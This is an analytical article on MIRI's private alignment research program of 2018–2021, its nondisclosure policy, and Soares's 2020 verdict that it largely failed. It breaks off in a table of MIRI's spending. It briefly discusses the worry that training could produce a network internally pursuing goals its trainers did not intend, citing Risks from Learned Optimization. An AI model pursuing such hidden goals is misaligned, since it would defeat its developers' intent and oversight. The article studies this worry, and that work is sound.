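# MIRI's private research program of 2018 to 2021 and how it ended

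## MIRI and the research it kept private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of AI systems smarter than people. For most of its history it did technical research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. In 2017 it began a new line of alignment research, which became its largest effort, and in November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results private. In December 2020 its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the new work had "largely failed", but its technical content stayed private.

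According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organization in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence leads to greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, then called "the Friendly AI problem". From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities interested in existential risk and better reasoning. In 2013 it made mathematical research its main focus.

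### Agent foundations and deconfusion

That mathematical research is called agent foundations. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Traditional models sharply separate the agent from its environment. The agent receives inputs and takes actions, but never has to consider itself as part of the world. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than that world. It may have to reason about itself or its successors, and its parts may work against each other. Agent foundations researchers study what sound reasoning and decision-making would look like for such a system.

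Logical induction is a good example of the published work. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it leaves open how confident to be in a theorem nobody has proved yet. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them, and improves those probabilities as it computes for longer. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) acknowledged that logical induction was not useful to practicing machine learning researchers and was not meant to be. Many people in the field doubted that such work would ever reduce the risk from AI. Rice and Manheim (2022) described this kind of research, also called "highly reliable agent designs", as among the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

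MIRI defended the work by appealing to an idea it calls deconfusion, which Soares defined as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His simplest example was infinity. Subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation confused the best mathematicians of 1700, but it does not confuse a student today, because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts and passed them on. On this view, logical induction was valuable because it made it possible to write down a theory of sensible probabilities for mathematical facts, which nobody could do a few years earlier.

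His other comparison came from physics. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electrical and magnetic phenomena, guided by an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work, invented a formal language for it, and reduced those pages to a few lines of equations that any trained physicist could use. Soares placed MIRI's current research at the notebook stage, "at best", and expected the equations to come later. The comparison is somewhat flattering to MIRI, because Faraday's intuitions turned out to be right, and sound and mistaken intuitions can look very similar before anyone has formalized them. Soares conceded part of this, writing that for the time being people would have to detect deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding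 made possible.

### How the private program began

MIRI first announced the new research in the spring of 2017. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) described plans for "very preliminary and exploratory" safety research that would stay private at least through late 2017. The staff had recently come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, somewhat sooner than before, and they wanted research that could produce useful results in time.

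According to Soares, the program grew out of distinct ideas that he, Yudkowsky and the MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein had before it was announced. Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the work around 2015, and at least one of the directions drew substantially on alternatives that Soares was considering that year. Meanwhile, work was shrinking on a different MIRI agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", a set of problems closer to contemporary machine learning. In *2017 in Review* (2018), MIRI explained that it had found those problems less obviously tractable than its others, and that the researchers working on them had moved on to other projects, on good terms. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) recorded the departures of Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor and the addition of four full-time researchers.

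Unlike agent foundations, the program involved building software, both systems on which researchers could test their intuitions and infrastructure for repeating such tests quickly. This changed whom MIRI could hire. Agent foundations needed what Soares called a relatively atypical breed of mathematician, but he believed that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the new work. In its December fundraiser, MIRI (2017) announced its first engineering hires, Jesse Liptrap from Google and Nick Tarleton from the search startup Quixey, and set a goal of adding about ten more research staff within two years. MIRI had money to hire, partly because cryptocurrency holders had given generously that year. Its spending rose from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to $7.7 million in 2020. Those totals also cover public research, recruiting and relocating staff during the pandemic, so they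 give only an upper limit on the program's cost.

Although the tools had changed, Soares presented the program as an attempt to solve the same problem from new angles. He warned engineers that anyone uninterested in logical inductors would probably not enjoy the new work either. He also said that while concentrating on the new directions, he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which asks how an agent that relies on formal proof can justify trusting a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. In that year's fundraiser, MIRI (2018) listed his paper on it as forthcoming. The problem belongs to agent foundations, so little can be learned about the new directions from the result.

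### Three themes, and the case against gradient descent

Soares summarized the program in three themes. He was writing partly to recruit engineers and deliberately withheld the technical details, so readers can learn from the themes what MIRI hoped to build but almost nothing about how.

The first was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent. Optimization here means any process that searches for whatever scores best by some measure. Gradient descent is the form of it that trains neural networks. A network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training starts with a measure of error, L, on a set of examples. The computer works out how L would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then shifts all of them a little in the direction that reduces the error:

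new parameters = old parameters − (step size) × (gradient of L)

It then repeats this many times. The method works for almost any task in which a computer can measure error, which is a large part of why it has succeeded. But the programmers choose only the error measure and the general shape of the network. They do not write the procedure that the finished network follows, and they cannot easily work it out from the parameters.

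One of MIRI's two objections to building AGI this way was that the systems would be opaque. In its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI argued that developers would need to explain which problem each part of their system was solving and how the parts interacted, much as the builders of secure software can explain why it has no unforeseen holes. It expected that with most approaches to AGI, developers could do this after the fact only by accepting delays of several years. Soares thought extra robustness work on existing systems would not help enough, because an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align.

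The other objection concerned goals, and Soares made it with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favored genes that spread, but it produced human brains that pursue things that merely correlated with spreading genes. People enjoy ice cream and video games, and they invented birth control. A network trained very hard to do well at one thing might likewise end up internally pursuing something else that correlated with good scores during training but would stop doing so later.

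A replacement would need the breadth of gradient descent without these defects. Soares did not ask it to be as fast or convenient as modern machine learning, and he said that the algorithms MIRI was investigating would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. He also granted that many ways of attempting this are "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed". The goal was in tension with MIRI's own forecasts. In 2017 its staff had written that shorter timelines made AGI more likely to share features with present-day machine learning. A program to replace the basic method of machine learning could help only if somebody found the replacement, and developers adopted it, before AGI was built, and Soares did describe haste as essential.

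The second theme was to work out parts of cognition that could be "very transparent as cognition". MIRI seems to have wanted components whose workings a person could follow as thinking, rather than as arithmetic. Soares said he did not mean a return to "good old-fashioned AI", in which programmers write symbols and rules by hand, so that the system is readable but brittle. He also did not mean to ignore subsymbolic processing, the kind found in neural networks, where no single number has an obvious meaning. The approach MIRI wanted was apparently somewhere between the two.

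The third theme was to experiment with alignment problems "deeper" than any that researchers had yet put into a computational environment. Soares did not name these problems. The closest he came was to say, elsewhere in the post, that successful work might clarify, for example, whether there is a loophole-free way to put an upper bound on the amount of optimization inside an optimizer.

### What Haskell and type theory reveal

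The most specific public facts about the program concern its tools. Soares wrote that the researchers did much of their coding in Haskell and often thought about the code through type theory. Haskell is a functional programming language, in which programs consist largely of mathematical functions rather than commands that alter the computer's memory. Every expression in Haskell has a type, such as "whole number" or "list of names", and the compiler rejects any program whose types do not fit together. MIRI (2019) added in that year's fundraiser that experience with dependent types was also useful. A dependent type can mention particular values, so it can require, for example, that joining lists of lengths m and n yields a list of length m + n, and the computer will check that it does.

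Type theory is the mathematics behind such systems. In type theory, a type can represent a proposition, and a program of that type is then a proof of it. This explains why Soares put the questions "did my code type-check?" and "do we have a proof?" side by side when he described the feedback researchers could expect. The tools suit people who want their programs to embody a theory exactly and who care more about finding the right abstraction than about running large experiments. They are also consistent with Soares's remark that MIRI was not particularly focused on deep neural networks.

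The choice of tools reveals very little else about the research. A team could use Haskell and dependent types to write a new search algorithm, a simulated world for artificial agents or a tool for checking proofs, and outsiders who knew only the language couldn't tell which. Type-checking guarantees only that a program meets the specification its programmers wrote. The question that matters is whether MIRI had found a specification that captured anything important about alignment, and knowing the tools doesn't help answer it.

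Staff remarks give little detail about the research. In November 2019, MIRI researcher Buck Shlegeris took questions from the public under the title *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He described his technical work as thinking about various kinds of math and implementing related things. In the 2019 fundraiser, Soares's example of progress was the discovery that order theory, the study of relations such as "less than" and "contained in", was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He added "or something along those lines", so this may be an illustration rather than an actual result.

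The public software libraries of Edward Kmett, the best-known person associated with the program, are similarly poor evidence of what its private projects contained. MIRI announced in November 2018 that it had hired Kmett, a prolific Haskell developer famous for his work on "lenses", a technique for reaching into parts of larger data structures (MIRI 2018). His main project was his own, to make programming languages both efficient and highly reliable. After about 16 months, Kmett wrote that he worked "around the edges" of MIRI's research because some of what he wanted to do needed more outside feedback than working in private allowed, and that he sometimes helped with the private projects.

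### The public work of the same years

MIRI continued its agent foundations research during the private program and released several of its most influential publications in those years. *Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, set out the problems of an agent that is part of its own environment; the two expanded it in 2020. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three co-authors, analyzed the possibility that training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, with a goal its trainers did not intend. MIRI's researchers were thus publicly discussing a concern close to the one about gradient descent that had helped motivate the private program.

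Two more lines of research appeared in 2020. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agency without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment, and let the boundary depend on how one divides up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the true hypothesis is not among those the reasoner can consider. MIRI (2020) singled out these two as its most interesting public work of the year in *2020 Updates and Strategy*, the same post that contained Soares's verdict on the private program. That verdict does not settle the value of these two lines of research.

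MIRI wrote in 2020 that most of its research outside the program was also nondisclosed-by-default, its term for results that stay internal unless someone explicitly decides to release them. An employee doing confidential work in 2019 might therefore not have worked on the 2017 research directions at all. MIRI later eliminated its agent foundations team in a separate decision, which abramdemski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* was part of a change of strategy.

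### When the program ended

MIRI closed the program gradually. Soares's December 2020 statement was specifically about the attempt to build foundations for alignable AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the part that had most excited him. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the decision more broadly as "scaling back" work on the new directions. Some of the staff involved left, some moved to other experiments, and some stayed to try to rescue the research.

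MIRI scaled back its alignment research in "late 2020 and 2021", according to its end-of-year update (MIRI 2024). It continued to support the 2017 directions on a smaller scale through 2021 and 2022 while its leadership looked for a better plan, but the leadership did not settle on another technical program of the same kind. In 2023 MIRI turned to policy and public communication. It now says that technical research was its main focus until about 2022 (MIRI 2025).

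## Why MIRI stopped publishing most of its results

MIRI announced its new publication policy on November 22, 2018, in the post where Nate Soares outlined the private program. Under this nondisclosed-by-default policy, MIRI would release most results only after an explicit decision to do so, usually based, Soares wrote, on "a specific anticipated safety upside".

In most of computer science, researchers publish their results by default, and AI researchers routinely post papers to an open repository before anyone has reviewed them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI's decision to stop publishing most of its results as the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about dangerous research. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, told Axios that the decision was useful if only because others could learn from its consequences. OpenAI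 had written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its own publishing.

As Soares worded the policy, even a harmless result would stay internal unless somebody expected a particular benefit from releasing it. He did not specify who would decide, or when MIRI would look again at what it had held back. He did mention options between full publication and silence, such as sharing a finding only with other closed safety groups, or with groups strongly committed to security and the common good.

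He also warned that he was describing how he thought about the decision, not trying to give an argument that would persuade any rational person. MIRI may therefore have had better reasons than the ones it published, but donors and recruits still had to rely on the published ones.

### Haste, half-formed ideas and focus

MIRI wanted a coherent understanding of alignment before anyone built AGI, and Soares thought its researchers would reach it sooner if they spent their time on research rather than exposition. He believed they could clear up some confusions only after clearing up others, and that small communities had often made this kind of advance. He also thought outreach and field-building already made up most of the world's safety-motivated research activity, and that MIRI was better suited to working on the problem directly.

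This is a good reason to write fewer papers but a much weaker reason to keep results private, because a researcher in a hurry can post rough notes with little effort. Being in a hurry is also a reason to publish sooner, as Soares acknowledged. The later MIRI released a finding, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely it was that someone would waste effort rediscovering it.

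Soares doubted that rough notes would help many people. He wrote that most people in the field "look at us kind of funny" when MIRI staff get excited about logical induction, and he kept finding deep misunderstandings among people who had read MIRI's papers. He compared MIRI's work to Faraday's notebooks, which preceded Maxwell's equations, and thought practical scientists could skip it and wait for the equivalent of the equations.

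The history of Faraday and Maxwell fits open notes better than private ones, because Maxwell could read Faraday's work without belonging to his laboratory. Soares's point was that Faraday had no need to promote his journal. That may be true, but a researcher can avoid promoting notes and still let other people read them.

Donald Hobson raised a related objection in the replies to Rob Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong. He argued that many of the people who would eventually make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers, and that they would study whatever MIRI put online, including "any rough scraps". He suggested posting material once MIRI understood an area well enough to be confident that it was safe. Soares had conceded a narrower point, that a few outside researchers cared about the same problems and that the harm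 to collaboration with them was a real drawback.

Privacy was also supposed to help researchers concentrate. Soares wrote that people working alone or far from colleagues had often done early-stage science, perhaps because they could develop a new way of describing something without constantly translating it into terms other people used. He had been surprised by how much effort went into imagining how research would look to others. He noted that startup founders often praised "stealth mode" for similar reasons. He did not consider better concentration a major reason for privacy by itself.

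Ben Pace, another LessWrong commenter, found the point almost self-evident. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that three years of working alone in the 1940s had given him confidence in his own judgment. Pace thought the policy was sensible for an organization devoted entirely to research progress but "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field.

Examples like Grothendieck are weak evidence, because people remember the isolated researchers who turned out to be right. Founders who work in stealth eventually have to sell a product, and then they learn whether they were right. MIRI could also get some of the benefit without secrecy, since Soares had recently been encouraging its researchers to worry less about wide appeal even in the work they published.

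Saving time, sparing readers half-formed ideas and protecting concentration would be just as desirable if the research were harmless. These reasons concern how MIRI could work best, and they support giving publication a low priority better than they support a rule against it.

### How alignment research might speed up AI

MIRI argued that publishing could be dangerous because the concepts needed to align AI systems might also help people build more capable ones. Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain when this would and would not happen.

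His harmless example was interval arithmetic. A computer stores most numbers to a limited number of digits, so it has to round, and the errors can build up over a long calculation. In interval arithmetic, the computer replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. The rules for addition and square roots are:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

√[a, b] = [√a, √b]

In interval arithmetic, the computer rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true answer must lie between them. If it keeps three digits, the square root of 2 becomes [1.41, 1.42] instead of 1.41, and the user knows how large the error could be. This takes extra computation, and nobody can use it to make ordinary arithmetic faster. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights turned out to be like interval arithmetic, MIRI should distribute them as widely as possible.

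His worrying example was probability theory. Nobody can recognize cats in pictures with probability theory alone, and a programmer can build a network that recognizes them without thinking about probability very much. But the people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily. The usual measure of error for an image classifier is one illustration. The network assigns a probability to each possible label, and if it gives the correct label probability p, its error on that picture is:

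error = −log p

Minimizing the sum of these errors amounts to choosing the parameters that make the correct labels most probable, a standard method in statistics. A theory of alignable optimization might similarly lead to new kinds of AI, perhaps years later and through people with no interest in alignment. Soares thought that in that case it was much less clear that MIRI should distribute the theory.

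The examples explain the worry well, but they don't help a researcher tell which kind of insight he or she has. Soares thought this was very difficult to know in advance, and concluded that MIRI should be prepared for "potentially very long delays". It is hard to see when such delays would end, since almost any deep idea might prove useful for something. He gave no example of a MIRI result that had sped up AI, and relied instead on the general historical record of scientific insights with unexpected applications.

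This argument also conflicts somewhat with the claim that outsiders would get little from MIRI's notes, since people who cannot make sense of an idea are unlikely to build a more powerful AI with it. Soares could consistently hold both views because he was worried about what ideas might follow five or ten years after an insight. But somebody would first have to understand the insight well enough to extend it, and alignment researchers could presumably learn to do that too.

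The worry was more plausible for the private program than for most of MIRI's other research. One of the program's aims was a broadly applicable alternative to gradient descent, and developers who cared only about capabilities would want such a method if it worked well. Soares expected the danger mainly if the research substantially succeeded, so MIRI had less reason to hide ideas that were failing. However, a method could fail as an approach to alignment and still be useful for capabilities.

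The danger of publishing also depended on how soon AGI would arrive. If deep learning was close to AGI, Soares reasoned, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence capabilities research, and most of their value would come from applying them directly to deep-learning systems. Staff disagreed about timelines, and he was unwilling to choose a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but the danger of publishing was greatest if AGI was far away, while another of MIRI's reasons, the need for haste, was strongest if it was near.

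Soares had weighed the same risk differently three years earlier, in a public question-and-answer session in June 2015. Asked whether MIRI might publish ideas that helped others build unsafe AI, he called the possibility of improving capabilities "the price you have to pay". He expected unaligned AI by default, so he thought faster progress would mostly bring forward disasters that were coming anyway, while alignment research created at least some chance of avoiding them. He said a good theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty would probably shorten timelines, but he preferred ten years and systems built on a decade of formal theory to twenty years and systems built from nineteen years of hacks and one year of patches.

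The 2018 policy was an attempt to reduce the risk of sharing MIRI's findings, or at least to postpone it. Soares still believed that the findings would have to reach the people building AI to be useful. Secrecy could therefore postpone the risk, and perhaps reduce it if MIRI found developers it trusted, but could not remove it entirely.

Soares later applied the same reasoning to interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. He presented it as a tradeoff and left open whether the reasons for keeping such research private should outweigh the reasons for publishing it. This is a weaker claim than the 2018 policy needed, since MIRI had already decided to keep most of its own work private.

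### Thinking freely in closed rooms

MIRI's most unusual argument was that expecting to publish limited the ideas its researchers would consider. Soares wrote that many of them flinched away from ideas whose implications for AI capabilities they had not yet thought through. When they expected to work in public, they were implicitly asking themselves to have only ideas that were safe to share with everyone. He thought this ruled out a wide range of ideas, perhaps including most of the deep ones MIRI was looking for.

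MIRI had tried retreats and designated rooms where everyone knew that no idea discussed there would be shared outside without a slow process and everyone's active support. Researchers reported thinking more freely there and brainstorming more widely. Soares was among those who had noticed feeling inhibited otherwise. Under the new policy, researchers could share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers later, before any wider release. Soares thought this helped them even when their fears about an idea later looked "paranoid or silly".

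David Manheim replied on LessWrong that he recognized the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain threats because the discussion could give bad actors ideas. He agreed that keeping what one thinks about separate from what one discusses has a real downside.

The evidence for the benefit is thin. Soares described researchers' impressions but gave no numbers and no comparison with similar retreats where people were free to talk afterwards. Time away from ordinary work might explain some of the effect. Researchers may also have thought more freely without thinking better, and Soares did not report that the closed sessions produced better results.

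Still, I would not dismiss the argument, because it requires only that researchers fear their work might be dangerous. MIRI encouraged that fear to some extent by training its staff to treat many insights as potentially relevant to capabilities until someone had shown otherwise. For people who think this way, a private period to develop an idea could be very helpful. But that period can end with publication, and the argument gives little support for keeping an idea private after researchers have examined it and judged it safe.

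Soares seemed to accept much of this a year later. Evan Hubinger, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, announced in *What I’ll be doing at MIRI* (2019) that his research would remain public by default. He and MIRI had agreed that his agenda was a reasonable exception. Soares commented under the post that if all the researchers involved in a program thought it should obviously be public, it should be, without much bureaucracy. He wrote that the policy was there "to enable researchers, not to annoy them". In its 2019 fundraiser soon afterwards, MIRI referred readers to Soares's recent thoughts on how it handled nondisclosure.

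Soares predicted that researchers who felt uneasy about publishing would benefit greatly from keeping results private by default. He also warned that the incentives in machine learning favored publication, and he expected many people to conclude too quickly that their work was safe. He wrote that the aim was to remove pressure to decide prematurely, not to override researchers' considered conclusions.

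This rule is noticeably looser than the one in the 2018 announcement, which usually required a specific expected benefit before a release. Now it was enough for everyone involved to consider publication obviously right. It is unclear from the comment what would happen if one of them disagreed. Hubinger's case also shows little about how easily results from the private program could be published, because he arrived with a public agenda of his own. Employees' later accounts of secrecy between colleagues are better evidence of how the policy worked in practice.

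### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder, and he expected the costs to be substantial.

| Expected cost | What Soares planned or predicted |
|---|---|
| Difficulty attracting and evaluating new researchers | MIRI would work hard to offset some of it |
| Less benefit from speeding up other researchers' progress | He was "not presently very worried" about it |
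| Less scientific feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere | MIRI would probably pay in full |
| Difficulty raising money, because donors could see less of the work | MIRI would probably pay in full |
| The social and logistical burden of keeping research private | MIRI would probably pay in full |

He said these costs had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier for most of its research. By 2018 it had more money. It also felt less responsible for outreach than it had before a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that brought many more people into AI safety.

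To make up for the loss in recruiting, MIRI relied on personal contact. It ran summer programs and, with the Center for Applied Rationality, four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists who seemed likely to meet its hiring standard. In December 2019 MIRI reported that it had added eight research staff in two years, with a ninth about to start, and that its hires and job trials typically came from the workshops. It had wanted about ten, so in numbers it had nearly made up for the loss. It is harder to know whether a short workshop identified good collaborators as well as working together in public would have.

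The list was mostly about drawbacks for MIRI. On LessWrong, a student writing as TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems of limited agency, pointed out that the work might duplicate insights MIRI already had. TurnTrout nevertheless understood the policy and thought it might be beneficial. Another commenter, John Maxwell, argued that independent teams could be useful because they were unlikely to share the same fatal flaw. He described a NASA practice of having three teams write the same software separately and using the majority result when the programs' outputs differed. But NASA can do this only because it has all three programs to compare, so separate alignment groups would also have to show each other their work at some point.

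The loss of outside feedback is the drawback that matters most for the program's later history. MIRI stated it clearly in advance and expected nothing in return except the benefits of privacy.

### A predicted speed-up without a test

Soares expected the policy to cause "a significant net speed-up" in MIRI's research. He wrote that MIRI had already found it helpful to let researchers have insights first and consider publication later. He did not say how large the speed-up would be, when it should become visible or what would show he was wrong.

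Nobody could have tested the prediction perfectly, because MIRI could not do the same research twice, once in private and once in public. Slow progress would not have refuted it, because open research might have been even slower. MIRI could still have published a way to judge the research itself. Soares wrote that its staff had long-term models of which "short-term feats" would indicate progress, but he did not list them. A list would not necessarily have revealed any methods. For example, MIRI could have said that it hoped to know by 2021 whether there was a loophole-free way to limit the optimization inside an optimizer, a question Soares had already mentioned in public.

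When somebody asked in 2015 how MIRI judged its own success, Soares listed papers, forum posts, collaborations and technical results by people outside MIRI, along with progress on the core problems. He called that last measure "a very fuzzy metric", and said this was why MIRI also had to track the more concrete numbers. Most of those numbers were of little use for judging the research that MIRI later kept private. In its 2019 fundraiser, MIRI instead relied largely on Soares's own sense of becoming less confused from week to week.

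## What MIRI itself reported, from first hopes to failure

MIRI's leaders publicly assessed the private program about once a year, usually in posts that also asked readers for donations or job applications. They gave almost no technical detail, but their wording changed considerably between 2017 and 2020, and readers can tell roughly when they lost confidence.

In its December 2017 fundraiser, MIRI reminded donors that with experiments "most things tried don't work", and said it did not want to create expectations of immediate success.

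By November 2018 the researchers were much more hopeful. Soares wrote that when Benya Fallenstein began the work's predecessor, her colleagues did not know whether her intuitions were right. They had since watched the research open up one exciting line of inquiry after another, and he wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some of them hoped it would eventually provide ways to attack every basic alignment problem. In a footnote, Soares restricted this to the problems of building an AGI that performs limited tasks rather than one that acts with full autonomy. He still called the program "blue sky" research, and guessed that most people outside MIRI would see no practical use in it.

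Soares's main evidence was how the work felt to the people doing it. He wrote that it seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than agent foundations did, so MIRI could now hire people whose research taste differed somewhat from its own. He was also encouraged by useful connections between strands of research that had looked unrelated. These are reasonable signs to look for in a young field, but people pursuing a mistaken approach can find them too.

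### The review of 2018

In its review of 2018, MIRI said progress on the new directions was "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations. In the same sentence, it said the work was going significantly more slowly than it would like, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. These statements seem to conflict, but perhaps MIRI had high expectations for the ideas and had always expected the engineering to take a while. Soares later gave this slowness as a reason for losing hope.

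The review also compared predictions with results, which was rare in MIRI's reports. Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, had predicted how much progress MIRI would publish in each area during 2018. He then scored the published work on the same scale, where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak-to-modest and 3 modest.

| Area of public research | Predicted | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
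| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models (how an agent can model a world that contains it) | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation (how an agent can trust a successor or helper) | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment (how to keep an agent's parts from working against each other) | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

The published work fell short of the prediction in three areas and exceeded it in none, partly because MIRI kept more of its research private that year than Garrabrant had expected. MIRI therefore warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress, and made no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell how much it would disclose.

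This was a loss for anyone trying to follow the private program, because MIRI could have scored the private work the same way and published only the numbers. Without something like that, outsiders had to rely on qualitative descriptions.

### "Steady progress" in 2019

In MIRI's December 2019 fundraiser, Soares told donors that progress that year had been slower than expected, but that he had "a sense of steady progress". He wrote that years could pass between sizable results in this kind of research, though a group pushing in the right direction should sometimes see several in quick succession. He expected exciting results on the core obstacles to alignment "reasonably soon".

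He was disappointed by how much time he had instead spent on "deconfusing myself and shoring up my frameworks". Deconfusion had been the goal a year earlier, but by December 2019 he was treating it largely as preparation for results that had not arrived.

The two views are compatible, since becoming less confused is supposed to help researchers solve problems eventually. But a researcher who felt less confused every week was succeeding by the 2018 standard and still getting ready to start by the later one. Donors could not tell whether two and a half years of preparation was normal or alarming.

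MIRI still planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021, expecting more people to speed up progress. In April 2020, it announced its largest grant to date and wrote that it was in an unexpectedly good position to grow (MIRI, 2020). Eight months later, its leaders stopped making the program their main effort.

### What "largely failed" meant

Soares said in MIRI's December 2020 update that the project had "largely failed, in the sense that neither Eliezer nor I have sufficient hope" to keep focusing their main efforts on it. Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, wrote the update.

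Soares's definition of failure was unusual because it was based on two people becoming less hopeful about the work, rather than on a wrong prediction or a system that did not work. They presumably had evidence for their change of view, but the only evidence he described was that the work was going slowly. He did not say that anyone had shown the approach to be impossible, or that any software had failed a test.

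MIRI used the word "failed" only for the central part of the program, the search for an alternative to gradient descent. Soares, who gave that verdict, did not mention the other two themes. Bourgon listed all three and wrote that senior staff had become more pessimistic about the approach after working on it further. MIRI was evidently disappointed with the whole program.

Soares could not tell whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the domain was inherently difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed. If MIRI had a good plan and carried it out badly, a better team should try again. If the domain was too difficult, a new team would need much more time or a more modest goal. If the theory was flawed, repeating the attempt would be a waste, and people with similar theories should check whether they had made the same mistake.

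Soares was still uncertain after more than three years, even though MIRI had set up the program partly to test its researchers' intuitions quickly with software. If the tests had worked as intended, they should have revealed something about the theory. Maybe the software was never ready for a decisive test, which would fit the complaint about software development in the review of 2018. Or maybe the researchers ran tests but could not agree on what they meant, since a failed experiment can nearly always be blamed on the implementation. The three explanations may also overlap, since people are more likely to make mistakes of both kinds in a difficult domain.

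### Giving up because of a deadline

Part of the reason Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope was that they believed they had a deadline. Suppose a research program needs another R years to produce something that AI developers can use, and somebody will build AGI in T years. If

R > T

then the program will be too late, even if its theory is completely right. Soares concluded that when work is going slowly enough, researchers are better off giving up and moving to projects with a real chance of giving the first AGI systems alignable foundations.

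This argument could hold even if nothing was wrong with the research. It depends on forecasts of R and T, neither of which Soares published. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 could have seen the same results and decided to continue. MIRI had started the program partly because it expected AGI sooner than before, so it knew from the beginning that it might not have much time. Over the following years, it apparently learned that R was larger than it had hoped.

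The argument is also strongest for people who have something better to do. MIRI had no better project in December 2020, and Soares described it as "regrouping" and looking for plans that might still work. Bourgon said MIRI might house a wide range of research approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry some theories and insights from the private program into its future work. Stopping without a replacement could still be sensible, because the same few people had to do the research and look for a better plan. Bourgon made this point about attempts to rescue the program, which would take time away from looking for alternatives.

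Many people at MIRI wanted to rescue the theory. Bourgon wrote that they, including Soares, still had some hope in it and thought they might be able to find and correct mistakes in how MIRI had approached the research. This suggests that Soares thought the other explanations for the failure were more likely than a hopelessly flawed theory. It may also help explain why MIRI did not publish the theory after giving up on it as a main effort. MIRI worried mainly about the consequences of publishing ideas that worked, and some of its staff believed these ideas still might work.

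### Continued pessimism about everyone else

Bourgon wrote that MIRI's research leadership remained "quite pessimistic" about most alignment proposals it had seen, and that MIRI's next projects were unlikely to resemble those popular elsewhere.

This is logically consistent, because the failure of one approach does not imply that another is easier. MIRI had criticized other approaches for separate reasons, such as the opacity of systems trained by gradient descent, and its failure to find an alternative did not make those systems less opaque.

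The failure did, however, give readers some reason to put less trust in MIRI's intuitions about what makes alignment research promising. In 2018 its leaders had looked at a range of approaches and concluded that their own was unusually promising. Two years later they decided they had been too hopeful. They had relied on much the same intuitions when they dismissed the alternatives. The best reply for MIRI is that its mistake was being too optimistic. If most approaches to alignment fail, as MIRI believed, it could easily be wrong about its own and right about the others.

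### How the decision came about

Because of the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers spent 2020 living and working together in small quarantine groups in fairly rural areas. Bourgon wrote that they had found this surprisingly beneficial because they got feedback faster, ran more experiments on the questions that mattered most for their plans, and changed direction more often. He called the move away from the private program the biggest of these changes.

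This explains the timing more specifically than Soares's statement does, and it implies that the researchers might have continued for longer if they had stayed in their Berkeley office. Bourgon offered it as evidence for the new way of working, at a time when MIRI was considering leaving the Bay Area. Still, MIRI had just given up its largest research effort and had little reason to invent a flattering story about quarantine.

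MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter. It told donors that it would make its case to them when its plans were more solid.

Nine days after the update, MIRI gave its newsletter subscribers a milder version. It said it had made "less concrete progress than we expected" and was looking for new approaches with better odds of solving the problem. Someone who read only the newsletter might not have realized that the executive director considered the central project a failure.

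### Spending, grants and staff

MIRI's finances are much better documented than its research. The spending and contribution figures below come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects data from Form 990, the annual tax return that American nonprofits file. The last column is a rough estimate.

| Year | Total spending | Contributions | Research staff at year's end | Possible cost of the program |
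|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | $5.8 million | about 11 | $0.4–0.7 million |
| 2018 | $3.7 million | $5.5 million | about 14 | $1.2–2.4 million |
| 2019 | $6.1 million | $4.5 million | 19 | $2.0–4.0 million |
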